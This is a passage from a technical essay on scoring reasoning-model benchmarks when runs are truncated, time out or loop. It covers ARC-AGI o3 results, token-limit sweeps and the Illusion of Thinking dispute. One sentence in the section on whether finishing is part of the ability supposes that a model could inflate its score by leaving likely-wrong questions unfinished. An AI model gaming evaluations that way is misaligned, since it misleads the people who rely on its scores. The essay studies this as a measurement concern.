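0.620 × 0.903 + 0.380 × 0.066 = 0.560 + 0.025 = 0.585.

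On AIME 2025, all 11 finished runs were right and all 19 unfinished runs were wrong, so the score of 11/30 (36.7%) equals the completion rate.

Similar scores can come from different numbers of finished and correct answers. The model scored 59.5% on the first AIME run and 58.5% on the rerun, but in the rerun it finished 11 more attempts and gained only three correct finished answers.

### Why finished runs can't stand in for the rest

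Oladri and colleagues attribute the lower score on AIME 2025 to the lower completion rate, "not a collapse in per-problem reasoning quality". Their evidence is that finished runs were 100% correct, compared with 90.3% on the older problems. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow. A model tends to finish the problems it can solve, so if it became much worse at hard problems, it might leave more of them unfinished, and its finished runs could still all be correct. There were also only 11 finished runs, and a model with a true accuracy of 76% would get all 11 right about one time in twenty.

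Their breakdown by difficulty shows how misleading it can be to score only finished runs. On the hardest problems, 11 to 15, the model finished 18 of 59 runs and got all 18 right. On the easiest, 1 to 5, 95.5% of its finished runs were correct. If unfinished runs count as wrong, the model's accuracy on problems 11 to 15 drops from 100% to 31%.

A jump in accuracy after dropping unfinished runs does not prove that those questions were harder. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of 288 science problems, dropped every problem on which Qwen3-32B gave an invalid response with reasoning on or off. Accuracy on the remaining 194 problems (67.4%) was 54%, up from 37% on the full set. *IsoSci* says this confirms that invalid responses were concentrated on harder problems. However, nearly all the dropped problems had scored zero. If all of them had, dropping them would raise accuracy to 37/0.674, or 55%, however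 hard they were. A better check of difficulty is how other models did on the same questions.

### o3 and ARC-AGI, April 2025

ARC-AGI-1 provides a well-documented case. It is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on 100 of these puzzles. The scoring problem still exists, although both models are now long out of date.

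ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at high reasoning effort answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, with 82% accuracy on those. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives a score of 0.37 × 0.82, or about 30%, while excluding them gives 82%. If all 63 missing answers would have been correct, the score would be 30 + 63, or about 93%. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 puzzles and scored 53%, with the seven missing answers counted as wrong.

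| Model and effort | Answered | Silence is wrong | Silence dropped | Bounds | Score in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 93 of 100 | 53% | 57% | 53–60% | not listed |
| o3, high | 37 of 100 | 30% | 82% | 30–93% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, high | 29 of 100 | 26% | 89% | 26–97% | 58.7% |

So high effort was either much worse than medium effort or much better, depending on the rule, and the bounds couldn't settle it.

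ARC Prize kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. Answers that came back early were more often correct than those that came back late, which suggested that the 37 it received were not a random sample. The models had also tended to fail the unanswered puzzles at lower effort. The testers concluded that the partial scores would probably overstate the models' abilities, and they expected broader testing to lower the scores.

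It did. The last column of the table comes from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published that June. Counting silence as wrong had put o3 about 30 points too low, and dropping it had put o3 about 21 points too high. If o3 did equally well on the original 37 puzzles in both tests, its accuracy on the other 63 was

(60.8 − 30.3)/63 ≈ 48%.

The same calculation gives 46% for o4-mini. The missing puzzles were harder, as the testers had suspected, but the models could still solve nearly half of them.

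Both simple rules would also have produced wrong rankings. Counting unanswered questions as wrong ranks o3 at high effort below o3 at medium effort, although the high-effort version later scored higher. If unanswered questions are dropped instead, o4-mini ranks above o3, but it later scored slightly lower than o3. Dropping them also puts o4-mini a point above the 88% that an earlier preview of o3 had reached with nearly unlimited computing power.

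The test setup seems to have been the main cause. ARC Prize's program used synchronous requests, which keep a connection open until the whole response is ready, and these kept timing out at high effort. Nothing in either report suggests that o3 was looping. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may leave out a reasoning level that it can't complete reliably, but it promises to say so and explain why.

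### Four rules compared

Here *c* is the completion rate, *a* is the accuracy on finished runs, and *f* is the accuracy of answers that the tester forces from unfinished runs. For simplicity, we assume that an unfinished run scores zero unless the tester forces an answer.

| Rule | Reported score | Assumption about unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | *ca* | All are wrong |
| Exclude | *a* | They would be as accurate as finished runs |
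| Force an answer | *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f* | Forced answers are a fair substitute |
| Report bounds | *ca* to *ca* + (1 − *c*) | None |

Excluding unfinished runs gives the same score as assuming they would have been right as often as the finished ones. In the o3 case, that meant assuming 82% when the true figure was probably closer to 48%.

#### Counting as wrong

This rule is simple and scores every model on the same questions, but a low score may reflect either missing answers or wrong ones.

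Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, asked GPT-5 to add binary numbers from 8 to 128 bits long, in four formats. With medium reasoning effort, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Most of these responses were at intermediate lengths, so in three of the formats accuracy didn't fall steadily as the numbers got longer, which would be strange if the errors came from the addition itself.

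Excluding the truncated responses would raise accuracy by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. If *c* is the share of responses that finished and *a* is the accuracy among them, the gain is *a*(1 − *c*), which can't be larger than the unfinished rate, 1 − *c*. So at one length, at least 58% of the responses must have been cut off. The choice of rule didn't change any of the paper's pass-or-fail grades, which depend on whether accuracy reaches 90% at the longest length, but it would make a graph of accuracy against length look very different.

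Even a small number of unfinished runs can exaggerate a trend if they cluster. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models know when to act on a request and when to ask a question first. GPT-OSS-120B ran out of tokens on 92 of 4,320 tasks. Counting these as wrong gives 83.5%, excluding them gives 85.4%, and crediting them all gives 85.7%, so the rule hardly matters for the total. But 77 of the 92 were among the largest tasks:

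| Task size | Truncated, of 1,440 | Counted as wrong | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| 8 | 77 | 80.8% | 85.4% |

Accuracy falls by 4.7 points from size 6 to size 8 if truncated responses count as wrong, but by about one point if they are excluded. The figures that exclude them are calculated from the published counts. We can't tell from the data whether the 77 missing answers would have been right.

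#### Excluding

The usual argument for exclusion is fairness to models that write a lot. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 models on long chains of logical steps, using a graphics card with only 8 GB of memory. It excluded responses that hit a length limit, including two from gpt-oss-20b, so as not to penalize reasoning models for the limits of the hardware. But it counted unreadable answers as wrong, including two from a 14B DeepSeek model.

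Excluding unfinished questions causes more trouble when two models leave different ones unfinished. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on logic problems about conflicting arguments, then tested it on other tasks. The model scored higher than before on GPQA Diamond, on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and on BBEH, a collection of very hard reasoning tasks. It also ran out of tokens less often on all three, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only questions that both versions had finished.

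The table adds a third comparison, which isn't in the paper. It drops each version's own unfinished answers and compares what remains.

| Benchmark | Truncated: before, after training | Gain, all questions | Gain, each version's truncated answers dropped | Gain, questions both finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 6.6%, 1.5% | +5.4 points | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.5%, 6.6% | +5.3 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
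| BBEH | 11.6%, 7.1% | +2.6 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, separate exclusion turns a gain of 5.3 points into a slight loss. The trained model finished more of the hard questions, which lowered its average, while the original model's average excluded those questions. The added column is approximate because the truncation rates come from one of three test runs and the calculation assumes that truncated answers scored zero.

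Comparing the two versions only on questions that both finished fixes this. By that measure, more than half of each gain came from questions that at least one version had left unfinished. On GPQA Diamond and BBEH, the remaining gain is small enough to be chance. However, the questions both versions could finish are probably easier than average. If training mainly improved the model's reasoning on harder questions, this comparison would not show it.

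#### Forcing an answer

A forced stop replaces the blank with an answer, which the tester can mark like any other. In the maternal-health test from the previous section, forcing a stop raised the score by 18 points and reversed the apparent effect of reasoning.

A score that includes forced answers measures the model combined with the tester's intervention, so a user who doesn't force answers won't get the same results. The intervention can even make the model more accurate than it normally is. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarted a model from many intermediate points in its reasoning and took the most common final answer, which was more accurate than the model's original answer. A fair comparison would therefore apply the same procedure to every model, and preferably report the score without it as well.

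Forcing an answer also gives models credit for guessing. With four options, a model that has worked out nothing will still be right about a quarter of the time. Forcing an answer also requires control over the thinking phase, so outside testers couldn't have done it with o3.

#### Reporting bounds

Bounds require no assumption about the missing answers. The lower bound counts them all as wrong and the upper bound counts them all as right, so the width of the range equals the unfinished rate. For o3 at high effort, the range was 30% to 93%, so the test established little about its accuracy.

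Bounds are more useful for comparisons when few runs are unfinished. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with a simpler training method that samples many solutions and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. Each test problem required filtering and transforming a range of integers to get a whole number, and the limit was 4,352 tokens. GRPO scored 77.8% with 7.6% of responses truncated, and the simpler method scored 66.9% with 3.1% truncated, an observed difference of 10.9 points.

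The worst case for GRPO counts all its own truncated responses as wrong and all the other method's as right:

77.8 − (66.9 + 3.1) = +7.8 points.

The best case does the reverse:

(77.8 + 7.6) − 66.9 = +18.5 points,

or 18.4 in the paper, which uses unrounded figures. GRPO stays ahead in both cases, so truncation can't explain its lead. These bounds cover only the missing answers. Random variation in the test is a separate matter, and Chaudhry's 95% interval for that runs from 6.7 to 15.1 points.

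On a harder set of problems, the same method can't show which model is better. GRPO scored 31.5% with 34.8% of its responses truncated, and the other model scored 28.5% with 14.8% truncated, so the difference could be anywhere from −11.8 to +37.8 points. Chaudhry drew no conclusion. He later reran both models with double the token limit, and GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one. Counting truncated responses as wrong had hidden part of GRPO's advantage, because its responses were longer and hit the limit more often.

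Some testers combine rules by setting a threshold. Before training, Chaudhry wrote a plan to flag any result with more than 5% truncation on the main test. *Seeking in Space* uses a 15% cutoff for leaving a model out of the ranking. Both thresholds are arbitrary, because the effect of truncation on a comparison also depends on how far apart the scores are. A two-point difference can depend on the scoring rule at 5% truncation, while a 40-point difference can remain even at 15%.

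### Numbers mistaken for answers

All four rules require the grader to identify unfinished runs, but many graders don't check for them. They search the text for a number, and a response that stops in the middle of a calculation usually contains many.

*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes a run in which QwQ-32B reached a 4,096-token limit while working on a competition problem whose answer is 797. The grader recorded its answer as 16,777,192, which is 2²⁴ − 24 and looks like a step in the working. With 8,192 tokens, the model finished and answered 34, after its own check had shown that 34 was wrong. Both runs score zero, but the model gave an answer only in the longer one. On another problem, two models ran out of tokens one step before the end, and the system reported full confidence in the numbers it had extracted.

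*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) still uses these rules. When there is no boxed answer, its grader takes the last number in the final 160 characters. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the last standalone letter from A to D. Taken literally, that could be the "A" at the start of "A better approach is". The paper reasonably includes a fallback because models sometimes give the right answer in the wrong format, but applying it to text cut off at the token limit is risky.

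A grader that misreads a response can lower a model's score or inflate it. *Grading the Grader* (2026) found that a rule that takes the last number as the answer often picks up a step counter and marks a correct response wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that if the answer is 5, the phrase "5 apples remain after step 2" would count as a match. Such coincidences are unlikely when answers have several digits but common on four-option questions, where a stray letter is right about a quarter of the time. If 20% of responses were cut off and the grader found a letter in each, chance matches would add about five percentage points to the score.

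This may explain some of the unfinished AIME runs that Oladri and colleagues scored as correct. Their grader looks for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and otherwise takes the last number. They believe the five correct unfinished runs in the rerun came from memorized answers, because none of the 19 unfinished runs on the newer AIME 2025 problems was correct. But if the true rate of correct answers in unfinished runs were 6.6% on both sets, 19 runs would still contain none about 27% of the time. A model that loops after solving a problem will tend to repeat its answer, so the last number in the text could easily be the right one. Reading the five responses would show whether this happened. If all five are scored as wrong, the score falls from 58.5% to 56.0%.

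Using another model as the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five models judge replies from an AI dental coach, 35 of them cut off and 365 complete. All five judges gave the cut-off replies lower marks for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness (0.807 against 0.781). The cut-off replies all came from one small model, so other differences between the replies may have affected the scores.

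The simplest protection is to check the stop reason before looking for an answer. Chaudhry's grader also falls back on the last number in the text, but never for a response that reached the token limit. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instructs model graders not to work out an answer from the intermediate steps and allows the verdict "undetermined".

Very strict format rules also cause scoring errors. An earlier version of Chaudhry's grader accepted only an exact answer line. Out of 49,600 responses, it marked 3,326 correct ones as wrong, many of them just because the answer was in bold. It also made 678 problems look hard when the model had answered them correctly.

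### Is finishing part of the ability?

One reason to score a missing answer as wrong is that the user pays for the tokens and gets no answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, counts seventeen responses as errors because they used all 32,768 tokens without giving a final answer. Its benchmark measures "usable decisions from a single attempt under the stated configuration". Deciding when to stop checking is also part of solving a problem with limited resources. And if unanswered questions were excluded, a model could raise its score by never finishing those it was likely to get wrong. Overlong filtering creates a similar incentive during training.

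The case against counting truncated responses as wrong is that the tester chose the token limit. Verma argues in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that an evaluation with many truncated responses measures the token budget and not the model. He recommends checking the truncation rate before trusting any score and, if it is high, repeating the test with a higher limit. Li and colleagues take a middle position. They count truncated responses as failures but describe them as failures to deliver an answer, since nobody observed an error in the reasoning.

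Knowing the cause resolves much of this disagreement. A model that repeats one sentence until the tokens run out has failed, and that should probably count against it. A dropped connection, which is probably what happened to o3, is not evidence about the model. Slow but useful reasoning is harder to score, because whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the limit was reasonable, which the next section discusses.

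The right scoring rule also depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model for a product with a fixed limit should count blanks as failures, whatever caused them. But testing whether reasoning improves a model's answers requires separating whether the model finished from whether it was right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) therefore compares thinking and non-thinking runs only when both give readable answers at similar rates.

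*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, shows why this is a sensible precaution. The paper examined a sample of 25 questions that the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B got right and the thinking version got wrong, and attributed 18 of the errors to a failure to settle on a final answer. The thinking version had often found a plausible route to the solution, and its reasoning was not obviously worse.

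## Token and time limits: how they change scores and comparisons between models

The most direct way to test whether a limit is reasonable is to change only the limit. Doubling a low limit can raise a model's score by 40 points or change which model ranks first, while raising an already generous limit may change almost nothing.

### One model at seven limits

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions at seven token limits, keeping the prompts, greedy decoding and grading rules the same.

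| Token limit | Truncated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Nearly all of the gain came from raising the token limit from 128 to 512, because the model's responses averaged about 290 tokens when they weren't cut off.

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, but the grader marked 51.55% correct. At least 10.75% of all responses therefore ran out of tokens and were still marked correct, perhaps partly because the grader treated numbers in the working as final answers.

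Qwen3-8B's responses in this test were so short that it seems to have answered without a thinking phase. In a separate run with thinking on and a 256-token limit, the model used all its tokens on reasoning every time and never began an answer. It still scored 8.4%, which can only have come from numbers in the reasoning.

Verma found that raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens made almost no difference. Only seven of the 1,319 answers changed. One went from right to wrong, and none were corrected. The average response grew by 2.9 tokens, or about 3,800 in total, which is roughly what a single response running to the new limit would add.

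So a high limit adds few tokens if the model nearly always stops on its own, but many more if runs often get stuck. If a fifth of runs never end, raising the limit from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens adds about 4,900 tokens per question on average without producing any more answers.

Reasoning models need far more tokens on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues raised the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens for the 1.5B distilled Qwen on the harder MATH-500 problems, and the share of unfinished runs fell from 44% to 11%. Three quarters of the runs cut off at the lower limit therefore only needed more tokens. If every run had the same constant chance of stopping at each token, the share would have fallen to about 4% (0.44⁴), so some of the remaining runs were probably much slower than the rest, or stuck.

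### How a low limit changes the ranking

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether five small non-reasoning models had memorized GSM8K questions by comparing each model's accuracy on 200 original questions with its accuracy on two reworded versions of each. Their first limit, 320 tokens, cut off between 11% and 41% of the responses, so they reran the test with a limit of 768.

| Model | Truncated: 320, 768 tokens | Score on original questions: 320, 768 tokens |
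|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3%, 0% | 82.0%, 87.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3%, 0.2% | 72.0%, 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8%, 0% | 71.0%, 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7%, 0% | 47.5%, 69.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5%, 2.0% | 47.5%, 48.5% |

Phi-3-mini was 11 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 320 tokens, but 5.5 points behind with a limit of 768. The two smallest models tied under the lower limit, but Qwen2.5-1.5B led by 21 points under the higher one.

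The higher limit may not explain all of the gain in scores, because the researchers also changed the answer extractor. The new one accepts boxed answers, which the two Qwen models usually gave instead of the phrase that the first extractor expected. The higher limit could still account for the whole gain, because the score rose by less than the truncation rate fell in all five models. Rescoring the saved 320-token responses with the new extractor would show how much it contributed.

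Raising the token limit increased OLMo-2-7B's score on the original questions by 14.5 points, but it hardly changed the comparison Opoku and Banahene were interested in. The model scored 1.5 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones under the lower limit, and 0.8 points higher under the raised one. The lower limit had cut off similar shares of responses to the two kinds of question, 24.5% and 25.8%. A low limit distorts a comparison less when both sides need about the same number of tokens, but two different models often need different numbers.

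### Should every model get the same limit?

A single limit for all models penalizes the ones that write more. This is appropriate when evaluating models for a product with a fixed limit, but not when testing which model can solve more problems. Letting every model finish removes the penalty, but some models then use far more tokens than others.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) sets separate token limits for base, instruction-tuned and thinking models. Its benchmark tests whether models can keep track of a long series of changes or learn a pattern from many examples, with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Base models got enough tokens for the answer, instruction-tuned models got 256 extra tokens, and thinking models got about 16,000 extra tokens and an instruction to finish within them.

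Thinking models thus had more than 60 times as much extra room as instruction-tuned ones. Many of them, especially the Qwen models, still ran out of room before answering on some tasks. The thinking models Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B also scored far below their base models.

Yen and colleagues then tried limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some scores improved up to 16,000 but leveled off after that. The researchers conclude that more thinking doesn't help.

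For at least one task, the limits were probably too low to test this. In the cup-swapping task, the model has to work out where some balls end up after a long series of swaps. In a printed example with a 128,000-token input, a Qwen model wrote out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at number 817. If most of the input consists of swaps, copying them all would take roughly as many tokens as the input itself, so limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens would both be far too low for that method. The model could use a better method, but the lack of improvement between the two limits doesn't show that reasoning is useless here.

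Scores can therefore level off because nearly every run finishes, as in Verma's test, or because the unfinished runs need far more tokens than any of the limits allow. The truncation rate at each limit shows which explanation applies.

Another option is to give each model the same total number of tokens and let it make as many attempts as fit within that budget. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to compare DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, V3. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The non-thinking models did about as well as the thinking ones on MATH-500 but worse on AIME. The method assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among several wrong ones.

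### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The paper, which Apple researchers released in June 2025, became famous for a different experiment. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and gradually made each one larger. The main models had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size.

Beyond a certain problem size, accuracy dropped to almost zero. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, although most runs were well below the token limit. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

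Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

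#### Lawsen's objections

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the test design caused most of the failures. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with writing most of the paper.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
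| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |

A complete answer for 13 or more disks wouldn't fit within 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, when the list of moves was still short, as Lawsen acknowledges. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models rewrote the whole list after every move, which would have reached the limit at seven disks. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong.

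The revised argument is that the models chose to stop. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their answers were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake. The program is also a standard programming exercise that they had probably seen in training.

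The other main objection is that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across, but the original test included such puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure.

#### Apple's reply

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They say their main findings still hold, because the models had mostly failed at smaller sizes. In River Crossing, failures began with the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have run out of tokens.

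The chance of an error at each move must also have risen with the size of the puzzle, so the mistakes don't look like random slips that add up over a long list. If a model made an error about once every 40 moves at every puzzle size, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time.

Another experiment tested whether random sampling caused the failures. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks, while with sampling it solved 18.2% of these puzzles. The difference was larger in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, where R1 solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with sampling but almost none with greedy decoding. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that sampling didn't cause the failures, which seems right. But their four-block example can be solved in seven moves, so R1's near-total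 failure with greedy decoding is surprising. Greedy decoding may have caused R1 to loop, as it does with the distilled models. The stop reasons for these runs would help show whether it did.

#### Later replications

Two later studies support Apple's view that the token limit didn't cause the Tower of Hanoi failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the puzzle and found no truncation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long list. It still failed consistently once the puzzle had about eight disks.

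The River Crossing results support Lawsen's argument. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved versions with as many as 100 pairs. Those versions are simpler than their size suggests because the boat holds four. Two pairs can row across and one pair can row back, repeatedly, which takes 197 trips for 100 pairs. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

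#### Why did the models use fewer tokens?

None of this fully explains why the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. Those runs ended early with tokens left, which is the opposite of non-termination. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a limit on the models' ability to reason, while Lawsen attributes it to a choice to avoid a very long answer.

Gemini's token use also dropped on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, even though each request was for only a few moves. This counts somewhat against Lawsen's explanation. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues caution that total token use is hard to interpret, because an attempt that fails early uses fewer tokens.

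Apple's averages could also be too low because Shojaee and colleagues removed responses that didn't follow the required format, which included a full list of moves. A run that hit the 64,000-token limit while still thinking would have no final list, so this filter may have removed some of the longest runs. They don't report how many responses they removed. Publishing that number and the stop reasons would show whether the filter affected the averages.

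### Time limits and agents

Because servers vary in speed, the same time limit can allow very different numbers of tokens. At the speeds estimated in the tests on traditional Chinese medicine, a ten-minute limit would have allowed about 109,000 tokens in August but about 60,000 later. A time-out may also have a cause unrelated to the model, as with o3's missing answers on ARC-AGI.

Agents can fail to finish in other ways. An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, using tools to edit files or run commands, until it submits its work. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) had agents build 104 Python libraries from written descriptions, with nobody to answer questions.

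| Model | Never submitted | Submitted in under 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 46.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9% | 0% |

The first column combines agents that ran out of time with agents that stopped to wait for the user. GPT-5 probably belongs mostly in the second group, since it often stopped to ask whether to continue and averaged only 78 turns per task, compared with 181 for Claude Sonnet 4. Automatically telling agents to continue would separate the two groups, because waiting agents would start working again.

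An agent that never submits may still have done useful work. The benchmark tests whatever files the agent leaves behind, and GPT-5's libraries passed 21.7% of the tests on average. This average would have been much lower if every task without a submission had been scored as zero.

Agents can loop too. *NL2Repo-Bench* reports that Gemini 3 Pro often got stuck in loops in the agent software used for most models, so it was tested with different software. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns on the Tower of Hanoi. In most trials the pair made legal moves but went back and forth without solving the puzzle. Every reply in such a loop ends normally, so a token limit on each reply wouldn't catch it, and agents also need a limit on the number of turns.

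That limit affects scores as well. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, scores rose steadily as the researchers increased the limit from 50 to 200 turns.

### What to report with a score

Many papers leave out basic details of how they ran their models. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that ran language models on local hardware. Only about 36% of the papers that released no code named the software that ran the model. In the same survey, one distilled reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, even with the same weights, prompts and decoding settings.

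To let readers judge the effect of unfinished runs, a report needs at least:

- **The limit.** This includes any limit on time or turns, and whether the thinking and the answer share one token limit. If models had different limits, the report should give each one and the average number of tokens used.
- **The decoding settings.** Temperature and any repetition penalty can change how often a model loops. The exact model version and the software matter too.
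- **The truncation rate for each model.** An average across models can hide one that rarely finishes. Stop reasons and the spread of response lengths help to explain the rate, as do separate counts of thinking and answer tokens.
- **The scoring rule.** Readers need to know whether unfinished runs count as wrong, and whether the grader looks for answers in truncated text.
- **Scores at several limits.** Two or three are often enough to show whether a model's score is still rising, or whether the ranking changes.

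To choose a main limit, Verma recommends raising it on a separate sample of questions until truncation is close to zero and the score has stopped improving. Both conditions matter because scores in *LEAPS* leveled off even though some models had been running out of tokens. The limit also needs to be chosen separately for each model and type of task. A limit of 1,024 tokens was enough for Qwen3-8B without thinking on grade-school problems, but 16,384 was too low for 11% of the 1.5B distilled Qwen's runs on harder problems.

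A tester can compare several limits by running the model once at the highest limit and checking which of the saved responses a lower limit would have cut off. If a test has already used a low limit, the tester can continue the truncated responses from where they stopped. Restarting them would give the model a second try at only the questions it didn't finish.
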